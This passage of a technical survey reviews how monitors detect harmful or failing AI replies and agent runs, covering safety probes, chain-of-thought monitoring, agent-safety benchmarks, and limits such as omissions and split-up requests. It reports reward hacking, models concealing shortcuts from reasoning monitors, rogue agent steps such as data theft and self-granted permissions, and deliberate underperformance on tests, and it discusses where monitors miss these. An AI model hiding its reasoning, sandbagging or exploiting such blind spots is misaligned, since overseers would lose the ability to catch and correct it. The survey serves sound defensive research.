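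*AERIC* reports an AUC of 0.714 for its monitor and 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which safety depends on context. On a set of harmful advice, the AUCs were 0.858 and 0.822. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These AUCs use the score at the end of each reply, so they measure how well each monitor classifies complete replies.

The forecasting probe alone did poorly on harmful advice, with an AUC of 0.687. Adding the probe for cautious replies raised this to 0.843, and adding the third probe raised it to 0.858, so most of the improvement came from recognizing safe replies.

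*AERIC* tests timing on 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. The monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64.4% of them, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. In 57.5% of cases, the alarm came within the first eight tokens. But the test didn't check whether the replies were harmful, and Qwen3-8B may have refused many of the requests, so the results don't show how often the monitor caught a harmful reply early. When it raises an alarm that early, the monitor may also be reacting mainly to the request. The comparison also doesn't hold false alarm rates equal, because the new monitor's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe replies in a calibration set, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its standard settings.

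### Detection delay at equal false-alarm rates

A fairer comparison sets each monitor's threshold so that all have the same false-alarm rate. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) does this for three monitors guarding Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a separate model that reads the text. Another, Ant Group's SingProbe, reads activations from three of the guarded model's layers.

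The third, ToRA, is the paper's own method and falls between the other two. It runs the top half of the guarded model's layers a second time for each token, with small trained changes that adapt them to judging safety. It reuses the model's stored record of earlier tokens and doesn't change the model's output.

Zibakhsh and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,703 safe replies, then tested the monitors on the 813 harmful replies that Kavumba and colleagues used for StreamGuard. The delay is the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe passage and the alarm.

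| Monitor | Detected at 5% false alarms | Delay | Detected at 1% false alarms | Delay | Extra time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens | 85.9% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens | 3.5% |

At the 5% false-alarm limit, SingProbe, which reads activations, flagged harmful replies no earlier than the text monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and missed more of them. ToRA was two tokens faster than either, or a tenth of a second at 20 tokens per second. Some of that lead may come from the decision rules, since Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA needs only one. The false-alarm limit made much more difference than the choice of monitor. Lowering it from 5% to 1% reduced each monitor's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points.

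The thresholds also didn't transfer well to other data. On safe replies from BeaverTails, the nominal 5% false-positive rate rose to 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3% for ToRA, but was 4.8% for SingProbe. SingProbe may therefore flag replies less readily than the other two in practice, which would explain some of its misses.

ToRA's detection speed depended more on its training labels than on its access to the model's internals. Qwen3Guard-Stream marked where the harm starts in each reply in the training data. A trial version trained without those marks detected 85.0% of harmful replies at the 5% limit, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5.

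Adapting the layers seems to help accuracy. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a small network on the three layers that SingProbe reads, using the same data and labels as a version of ToRA. The network reached an F1 of 72.5% on finished replies, compared with 81.5% for that version of ToRA. The original activations may contain the information needed to recognize harm, but a simple probe can't extract all of it.

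One version of the monitor in *PGuard* combines activations from several layers. Of the unsafe replies it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the reply. This percentage excludes the unsafe replies it missed, and the timing is measured from the start of the reply, not from the start of the harm. The request may also have triggered some of these early alarms.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

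Many models now write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or call a tool, so the in-time window can start earlier. Suppose the lender's assistant reasons at step 5 that it should send the customer's file to whoever requested it. A monitor reading that reasoning could raise an alarm before the assistant has drafted the email. A gate on outgoing email could still stop the leak later, but the earlier alarm would leave time for a slower check or a question to a manager. With a chatbot, the provider can check the reasoning before showing the user either the reasoning or any of the answer.

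*CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor one of its most advanced models for reward hacking during training. In reward hacking, a model earns credit on a programming task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Monitoring worked much better with access to the model's reasoning than with only the model's actions and outputs.

Reasoning can also mislead a reader. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, give the example of a model that calls a request illegal in its reasoning and then answers it anyway. They studied open-weight models that had become less safe after extra training on mathematics and science. A monitor saw a harmful request and the model's reasoning, and had to predict whether the model would refuse or comply.

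A linear probe on the activations predicted this better than readers of the text did. On three sets of harmful requests, its F1 was between 69% and 74%, compared with 51% to 55% for GPT-4.1-nano. In a smaller test with 60 examples, a probe trained on only 100 examples also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied the 100 training examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

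The probe's lead over text classifiers was less consistent. On two of the five models, a classifier that scored the reasoning paragraph by paragraph did better on a measure that covers all thresholds, slightly on one model and clearly on the other, although the probe still had the higher F1. Chan and colleagues calculated F1 for predicting *safe* answers, so the scores don't directly give the share of harmful answers caught.

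Chan and colleagues tested early prediction by applying the probe to partial reasoning. Its F1 was about 50% with none of the reasoning and rose steadily to between 75% and 80% with all of it. Random guessing scored about 27% on the shorter chains of reasoning, so the request alone supplied a good part of the signal. They estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning.

Predicting far ahead was harder. Probes trained to predict the answer that would follow another 50 sentences of reasoning had an F1 of 50% to 60% after 30 to 40 sentences, and 35% to 40% after five or fewer. Probes trained only on complete reasoning predicted these answers better, which suggests that whether these models comply is often determined early in their reasoning.

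These tests of early prediction used only probes. The human readers and GPT-4.1 judged reasoning that led directly to an answer, so their lower scores don't show how well a reader could predict from an early part of the reasoning. The tests also covered only one kind of harm, compliance with dangerous requests.

### When the reasoning leaves out the warning

Training can remove the evidence that a monitor looks for in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, so by then a monitor that relied on those mentions could have caught at most 63.6% of shortcuts.

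Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). When the reasoning was visible to the penalty, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone tracking only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

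Even if developers avoid penalizing the reasoning, models may need to write less of it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

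Activations might fill part of this gap, since Chan and colleagues' probe did well on reasoning that misled people. But they didn't test it on models that had been penalized during training for what they wrote.

Suppose 10% of a model's solutions use a shortcut, and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions one. With Google's figures, if the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the solution would still have a 1.2% chance of using one at the start of the run and a 3.9% chance at the end. The lender could therefore stop its assistant early when the reasoning reveals a plan to send the customer's file, but it should still check the email when the reasoning looks harmless.

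## How early can a harmful or failing agent run be recognized?

A monitor can recognize a harmful step when the agent proposes it, or it can predict many steps earlier that the run will cause harm or fail. Recognizing the step is enough if a gate holds every risky action until it has been checked. Prediction matters when stopping halfway would itself cause harm, or when the check is too slow to run before every action.

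Monitors recognize openly malicious steps fairly well. Predicting failure from a run's first few steps is much harder, and most monitors do little better than guessing once researchers control for task difficulty.

### Malicious steps in programming runs

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors raise the alarm at the right step. The researchers collected 127 patterns of security incidents, such as hiding stolen passwords in network requests or installing a backdoor. For each pattern, language models wrote pairs of programming runs of the same task. The agent does the task faithfully in one run and starts misbehaving at a known step in the other. The runs average about 13 steps.

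The monitors read one step at a time, before the action takes effect. If r is the first rogue step and d is the step of the first alarm, then:

- The *early intervention rate* is the share of flagged rogue runs in which r ≤ d ≤ r + 3.
- The *intervention gap* is the average of d − r over the flagged rogue runs. If it is negative, alarms tend to come before the agent has done anything wrong.

These are the results on 108 rogue runs and their 108 clean counterparts:

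| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Gap in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging each step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of behavioral constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Text patterns, with GPT-4.1-mini for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns flagged most rogue runs, but usually for the wrong reason, because they match dangerous-looking commands that also appear in ordinary programming. Flagging every run at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, about the same as the patterns achieved. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight. That conclusion is too broad if it includes exact rules like the lender's payment cap, since there is no ambiguity about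 whether a transfer exceeds it.

The early intervention rate leaves out the rogue runs that a monitor misses. Multiplying it by the share of rogue runs flagged gives the share of all rogue runs caught within the window, which is 85% for GPT-4.1-mini and 20% for the text patterns.

A window of three extra steps is generous, because an alarm one step after the agent deletes a database is too late to prevent the deletion. On rogue runs, 93% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms came at the rogue step or later, but the median delay was zero, so most of its correct alarms came while a gate could still have blocked the rogue action.

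The task alone can't explain these results, since both runs in a pair have the same task and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 95% of the rogue runs but only 6% of the clean ones. The runs may still be easier to judge than real ones, because models wrote them and, as Felicia and colleagues acknowledge, the agents' written thoughts are cleaner than those in production logs. GPT-4.1-mini was also late more often on the subtler harms. Its early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions but 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, with about 18 runs in each category.

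A false-alarm rate of 5.6% per run would also be too high for most deployments, where rogue runs are rare.

### Careless steps in office work

An agent can also cause serious harm with no attacker and no bad intent. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reschedules a meeting and sends private notes to the wrong person without checking the recipient. The benchmark contains 596 runs of this kind, both risky and safe, averaging 24 steps.

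Wang and colleagues had models judge complete agent runs in one test and prefixes in another. For the prefix test, they cut each risky run just after its first risky action and mixed these prefixes with an equal number from safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average F1 on complete runs, at 80.3%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on prefixes, at 64.4%.

The two tests contain different proportions of risky runs, which makes the F1 scores hard to compare. The published scores imply the following detection and false-alarm rates:

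| Model | Risky runs flagged, complete → prefix | Safe runs flagged, complete → prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% → 40.3% | 24.3% → 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% → 45.0% | 40.4% → 13.0% |

Both models flagged less often when given only a prefix, so a lower threshold would recover some of the lost detections. It wouldn't recover all of them, because the difference between the two rates also shrank, from 63 to 34 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45 to 32 for GPT-5.5.

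Complete runs offer more evidence than prefixes because a risky run contains more than two risky steps on average, and later steps can reveal the consequences of earlier ones. But each risky prefix already included a risky action, and both models missed more than half of these prefixes. They failed to recognize actions that had already occurred, rather than failing to predict later ones.

Many of these mistakes can be seen only by comparing a step with an earlier one. "The email was sent" is an ordinary report unless the email tool has just returned an error, and so is a call to a document editor unless the account has read-only access. In the lender's office, a duplicate payment of a $300 invoice would look exactly like the original and could stay below the daily cap.

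Exact rules can catch some of these mistakes without a judge. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent submits a transfer without confirming the recipient and the amount. A gate like Agent-C can require that confirmation first. False statements about what a tool returned are harder to cover with rules because they can be worded in any way.

Guards built for chat text were of little use here. In a test where half the prefixes were risky, the version of Qwen3Guard for finished replies classified 51% of them correctly and flagged almost none of the risky ones.

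### Combining immediate and accumulated risk

Some harms consist of several steps that each look routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. The link exposes a confidential document only because of the earlier steps.

DreamGuard is a gate that gives each proposed action two scores. The immediate score, h, estimates whether the action would cause harm now. The prefix score estimates whether the run is approaching a harmful action. A small recurrent network calculates both scores, carrying a fixed-size summary of the run from one step to the next.

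For the prefix score, the training target at the harmful step is 1. At d steps before it, up to a fixed limit, the target is

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ)

where ρ controls how fast it falls with distance. With ρ = 2, the targets one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. These numbers measure how close the harm was in hindsight, so the score is not itself a probability of harm.

DreamGuard keeps two averages of the prefix score. One is a running average, a, that retains weak evidence for a long time, and the other, b, covers only the most recent steps. It then combines them with the immediate score:

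S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂a)(1 − w₃b)

With all three weights set to 1, scores of h = 0.2, a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 give S = 0.76. Several moderate warnings can therefore trigger an alarm together even if none would alone. The gate blocks the action if h is above a strict threshold, and puts it on hold if S is above a second threshold.

The formula treats a and b as separate evidence although both come from the same score, so S tends to overstate the risk. Lin and colleagues avoid relying on the exact value of S by taking the highest S from each of a set of harmless runs and using those values to set the threshold.

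DreamGuard was trained on runs from the *SafetyDrift* benchmark. On other runs from that benchmark, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and stopped 3.7% of harmless ones. The test was probably small, since these percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 harmless ones.

DreamGuard performed worse on other benchmarks with the same thresholds. On ASSE-Security, a set of agent runs involving data leaks and unauthorized access, it flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs, but only 34.8% before the first harmful action. It also stopped 9.8% of harmless runs on ASSE-Security and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

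A monitor can intervene early in many unsafe runs by stopping almost every run. Lin and colleagues tested a version of DreamGuard without its first training stage, which trains the network to predict the result of each action. On ASSE-Security, this version intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe runs, far more than the full system did, but it also stopped 92.0% of harmless runs.

*StepShield* and *DreamGuard* also define "early" incompatibly. *StepShield* gives no credit for alarms before the first rogue step, while *DreamGuard*'s timing measure counts only those alarms. A gate that prevents all harm by blocking each harmful action when the agent proposes it would have a perfect early intervention rate in *StepShield* but score zero on *DreamGuard*'s measure.

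On ASSE-Security, recognizing the current action contributed more than anticipating later ones. Removing the immediate score cut the share of unsafe runs flagged from 77.2% to 37.5%. Removing the prefix score raised that share to 83.4% but also raised the false alarm rate from 9.8% to 24.9%. The whole check takes about 25 milliseconds, so a gate could run it on every action.

### Warning of failure several steps ahead

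Most evidence about predicting further ahead concerns task failure, such as a programming agent whose finished code doesn't pass the tests. Failures are easier to study than harms because they are common and benchmarks can check for them automatically.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to raise an alarm at a failing run's *decisive error*, which they define as the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. Under this definition alone, the decisive error could often be the first step, since a different start might also have worked. When they labeled real failures, they therefore also had several language models check that the step contained a substantial error. Their 7-billion-parameter monitor located these errors more accurately than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

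Finding the decisive error is hard even in hindsight. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models 126 complete failed runs and asked which step caused each failure. The best of the 11 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, chose the right step in 45.2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. A live monitor has to make the same judgment before the run ends, when it is still unknown whether the run will fail.

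Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, avoid labeling individual errors. Their monitor learns only from whether each past run eventually succeeded or failed. After each step, it estimates

P(the run fails within H more steps | the prefix so far)

for a chosen horizon H. With an unlimited horizon, this is the prefix risk with failure in place of harm. A program turns each step into a structured record, and the monitor assigns the record to a mixture of 16 or 32 learned types of event. A recurrent network then updates the risk.

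The horizon affects how early the monitor learns to flag a failing run. With H = 3, only the last four prefixes of a failed run count as positive examples, so the monitor learns not to flag a run until it is nearly over, even if the decisive error happened much earlier.

Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over all horizons, the monitor flagged between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The table shows results for the shortest and unlimited horizons. "Run left" is the average share of steps remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

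| Benchmark | Failures flagged, H = 3 | Run left | Failures flagged, unlimited H | Run left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model asked for the same forecast, did much worse than PrefixGuard. On TerminalBench with H = 3, its AUPRC on a sample of prefixes was 0.107, where guessing would give about 0.07. PrefixGuard's AUPRC was 0.556.

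With an unlimited horizon, the failed TerminalBench runs that the monitor flagged had, on average, 71% of their steps still to come (62.3 / 87.9). But every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and Huang and colleagues say that performance on unseen tasks has not been measured. TerminalBench has over 34,000 runs of 89 tasks, so the monitor could have learned which tasks agents usually fail and recognized them from their opening steps. It may also have learned to recognize weak agents, since the runs come from 31 models.

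### Hard tasks and failing runs

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) at North Carolina State University measured predictions by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier. They calculated it over pairs of one failed and one successful run, counting tied pairs as half.

They begin with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. Now take a predictor that never looks at a run and simply gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs:

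| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | Easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| Easier task | Easier task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

The overall AUROC is high, at (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90, but within each task every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The predictor can't identify which of the ten attempts at the harder task will succeed.

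Same-task pairs make up 18% of the total in this example. In the study's datasets, which have hundreds or thousands of tasks, they make up less than 0.07%, so the usual AUROC barely measures whether a monitor can distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 80,036 programming runs by three Llama 3 models. A predictor given only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task reached an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks and 0.5 within a task. Without those attempts, a predictor that used only the task's description and the software project's name scored 0.598.

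They also trained predictors that did read the runs, with these results:

| Turns seen | AUROC across tasks | AUROC within a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The signal grows as the run goes on. In a fixed group of longer runs, the within-task score rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth, so the loss of short runs from the later rows doesn't explain the growth.

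Early monitors from other researchers did no better, with within-task scores mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. One of them, EarlyEval, reached 0.72 across tasks before the agent had done anything. Linear probes on the agent's hidden states didn't help much either, averaging about 0.51 within a task during the first ten turns. For one of the two models, there was enough data to rule out an early score much above 0.55.

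Stronger agents were harder to predict. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task score was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On programming runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a strong model, predictors still did no better than chance after 20 turns. Weak agents may fail visibly, for example by repeating the same error, while a strong agent's remaining failures may come from a subtle misjudgment that looks like competent work.

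These low scores don't show whether the monitors miss early signs of failure or whether those signs don't exist yet. All attempts by one agent at one task start with the same risk of failure. If the event that decides the outcome usually comes late, even the exact probability of failure given the actions so far would barely differ between attempts early on.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then asked how good a monitor must be to save computation by stopping bad runs. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success. Adding an early stop after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a 10-million-token budget, or 0.93 with 5 million.

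Those thresholds apply to wasted computation and shouldn't be applied to harm. Ray's rule for weighing trade-offs can justify intervening on weak evidence if the possible damage is large enough. Asking a manager to review a payment also disrupts the run less than abandoning it.

### Why "25% of the run" is not a usable checkpoint

Many studies test early prediction after a fixed share of each run, such as 25%. The number of steps up to that point reveals the run's final length, which in real use isn't known until the run ends. For example, if failed runs always end after 20 steps and successful ones after 80, the 25% mark falls at step 5 in failed runs and step 20 in successful ones, so a monitor can predict every outcome just by counting steps. In real use, a run at step 5 could be 25% or 6% complete.

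Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with their rebuilt version of Automata, an existing monitor. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the monitor's apparent performance at 25% came from information that a live monitor wouldn't have.

*CatchBench* shows the same problem more clearly. Zhao and colleagues tested monitors on the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run and on complete runs. In one set of programming tasks, SWE-Gym, failed runs tend to be shorter. A monitor that used the run's size and the dependencies between its steps had an AUROC of 0.742 from the first 25% of each run.

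That seemed to beat run size alone, which scored 0.629 in a linear model. But when Zhao and colleagues allowed a curved relation between size and failure, run size alone scored 0.794. Adding the dependencies to this model raised the score by only 0.005, well within the margin of error. Each prefix was the first 25% of a run, so its size also revealed the run's final length.

On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks where a run's length is a weak predictor of its outcome, no monitor reached 0.70 on any prefix or even on the complete runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good result at 25% of a run does not show that a monitor could raise an alarm at any particular time.

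A usable checkpoint depends only on what has already happened, such as the tenth step, the fifth minute, or the moment before the first payment. PrefixGuard meets this condition because it makes a decision after every step. Its "run left" figures use the run's final length, but only to measure afterwards how early the alarm was.

### Confidence before the agent has settled on an answer

An agent's own confidence might be a better guide to how its work is going than an outside monitor's assessment. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on research questions that require many web searches or expert knowledge. They asked agents based on five open-weight models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and checked how well this number predicted whether the final answer was correct.

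At the last step, stated confidence predicted correctness well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities scored above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't improve on stated confidence alone. These scores compare runs of different tasks, so even the modest early signal may partly reflect how hard the questions are.

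Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, an agent looks for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence falls from 70 to 55 over four searches that it later abandons, as it tries different combinations of clues. Then it finds the right person, and its confidence rises from 85 to 95 over the last three steps.

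On BrowseComp, the question set this example comes from, 86.8% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. A live monitor can't use this pattern directly, though, because the last switch can't be identified until the run is over.

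Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This approach suits research questions, because a wrong answer does no damage until someone relies on it. In the day's run of the lender's assistant, the money and the customer's file had already gone by the last step, so the approach would suit that assistant only for work that stays in draft until the end, such as a reply to a loan applicant.

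### What failure does and doesn't show about harm

A run can succeed at its task and still be harmful, or fail without causing harm. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of an online shop's customer-service agent against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The agent broke or tried to break a rule in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, and in 19 of the 94 failures. More than half of these 40 runs were successes, and a monitor trained to predict failure would have learned to treat those successes as good. In five of those 21 runs, the shop's software rejected none of the agent's calls.

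The lender's run could also count as a success, because the assistant paid both invoices, answered the emails and reported that the work was finished. A benchmark that checked only for those results would miss the broken payment cap and the leaked file.

Some harms may be easier to predict than ordinary failures. If a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to steal data, the risk rises sharply as soon as the agent reads it, and a monitor can read the same text. An agent that intends to do something forbidden may also write down its plan. The careless mistakes in *HINTBench* are more like ordinary failures, because an agent can work correctly for 15 steps and then skip a check without any earlier sign.

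Harm monitors can also mistake a risky task for a risky run. The pairs in *StepShield* rule this out for recognizing a rogue step, but *DreamGuard*'s 96.3% comes from a mixture of tasks, so it could partly come from identifying dangerous tasks.

Testing whether harm can be predicted would require many runs of the same task by the same agent. Researchers could run the lender's assistant on the same inbox 100 times, show the monitor only the part of each run before the assistant answers the request for the customer's file, and check whether the runs that ended in a leak got higher scores. A warning based only on the request would still be useful, because the lender could require approval for outgoing email whenever such a request arrives, but the lender couldn't use it to decide which runs to stop.

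## Which harms does a single transcript not reveal in time?

A transcript can be complete and accurate and still lack the evidence a monitor needs. The harm may lie in something the agent didn't do, in how one run differs from another, in what someone assembles from many separate requests, or in facts missing from the text. More information sometimes helps in these cases, but a better classifier doesn't.

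### Omissions

A transcript records what happened, so detecting a missing action requires knowing that the action was due. Suppose a user tells a medical chatbot that she takes blood thinners, and ten messages later asks what to take for a headache. If the chatbot suggests ibuprofen without mentioning the risk of bleeding, its reply may contain no false statement for a monitor to flag.

An omission also has no clear moment of failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed failed customer-service runs to look for a decisive step, which they defined as the first change to the company's database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) by a small Llama model had such a step. In the others, the agent stopped while the task could still be completed,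 often by politely handing the customer over to a human.

The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely. On a set of telecom tasks, 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures had one. The Llama model completed only 64 of its 660 runs, so it may have given up more often than a stronger agent would.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested detectors that look for repetition, which is a common sign that an agent is stuck. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones:

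| What the detector measures | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated tool calls | 0.570 |
| Similar text at different steps | 0.660 |
| Both kinds of repetition | 0.670 |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 |
| Number of steps in the run | 0.716 |
| Distance of the agent's activations from those in successful runs | 0.787 |

Counting steps detected failed runs better than any of the repetition detectors. An agent can fail by stopping early, without repeating itself, and the detector for repeated tool calls found nothing in 73% of the failed runs. A language model asked to judge the transcripts called 99% of the runs failures, and its estimated probabilities of failure ranked the runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.433). A successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one, and the difference is in the final state of the company's database.

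Activations gave the best results, but in runs without tool errors their AUROC was only 0.624. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, a quarter of the alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% would be correct if 1% failed. These scores are all for complete runs, so they don't show that a monitor could have raised the alarm while the agent was still working.

A more reliable remedy is to keep a list of what is due. In the lender's office, each payment could open an entry that stays open until there is a receipt, and the software could block the run from ending while any entry is open. A deadline on each entry would raise the alarm sooner. The ibuprofen case is harder because nobody wrote down the duty to warn in advance. A second model could read the conversation, list the warnings the user needs and check the reply before the user sees it, but it could miss the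 blood thinners too.

### Comparisons between runs

Rule D says that loan applicants who differ only in ethnicity must get the same answer. If the handling of each application counts as one trace, the rule is:

for all traces π and π′ of the assistant, if finances(π) = finances(π′), then answer(π) = answer(π′)

Here "finances" stands for everything in the application except ethnicity.

No single trace can violate Rule D. For example, the day's run includes a refusal at step 6, but an assistant that refused everyone with those finances would comply with the rule and produce exactly the same trace. The refusal therefore doesn't show whether the assistant is fair.

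Rule D is therefore a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. Each set of traces is the complete behavior of one acceptable system. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) defines a bad prefix for this setting as a finite set of traces, finished or unfinished, such that every system that could have produced them breaks the rule. For Rule D, one refusal and one approval with the same finances are enough to form a bad prefix.

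A monitor that stores past applications can detect violations of Rule D, but it can never confirm compliance, because the next applicant might reveal a violation. Suppose the assistant refuses one applicant on Monday and is about to approve a matching applicant on Wednesday. A gate could hold the second answer until someone has compared the two cases, but the first applicant was already refused two days earlier.

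A monitor can never tell whether some hyperproperties hold, however many runs it observes. The lender might require that for every refused applicant, another with the same finances and a different ethnicity is also refused. A monitor could never report a violation, because a matching applicant might still be refused later. It couldn't confirm compliance either, because the next refused applicant might have no match.

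A monitor can generate comparison runs itself instead of waiting for them to occur. Chalupa and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had a secret destination on a 10 × 10 grid. An observer could see only which area of the grid the robot was in, and runs with the same public instructions had to look the same to the observer, whatever the destination. A monitor that generated its own comparison runs typically found a violation after observing one or two runs. A monitor that only observed sometimes needed hundreds, and often stopped at 2,048 without finding one. When the instructions listed more than nine areas, the observe-only monitor never found a violation, because two matching runs almost never occurred by chance.

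The lender could likewise rerun each application with only the ethnicity changed before sending the answer. But the robot followed a fixed strategy, so one mismatch proved a violation. A language model usually picks its words at random, so it might refuse a borderline applicant on one run and approve them on the next. The lender should therefore compare refusal rates. If the assistant refused one version of an application 30% of the time and the other 40%, the lender would need about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical for a weekly audit but not before every answer. Changing the stated ethnicity also doesn't test whether the assistant reacts to a name or a neighborhood.

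Deliberate underperformance on tests is similarly hard to detect from a single transcript. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find security flaws, and the model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear less capable. Each wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The evidence would be a gap between the test score and the model's score on equally hard questions that look like ordinary work. The developer can create those questions by removing the signs of a test, but has to guess which signs the model responds to, whereas the lender knows to vary ethnicity. If the model underperforms everywhere, the comparison would show no gap.

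### Harm divided among harmless-looking requests

In a divided task, someone splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. Pramod and colleagues define it as a goal h and a list of requests q₁, …, qₖ such that:

- all the requests together achieve h
- no single request achieves h

The harmful tasks in their Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark have between 3 and 13 requests, with a median of 7. As before, an alarm is in time if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment, at message E, and the tool call that achieves the goal, at message X. If t is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the monitor should

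maximize P(E ≤ t ≤ X | harmful run), while keeping P(any alarm | harmless run) ≤ 10%.

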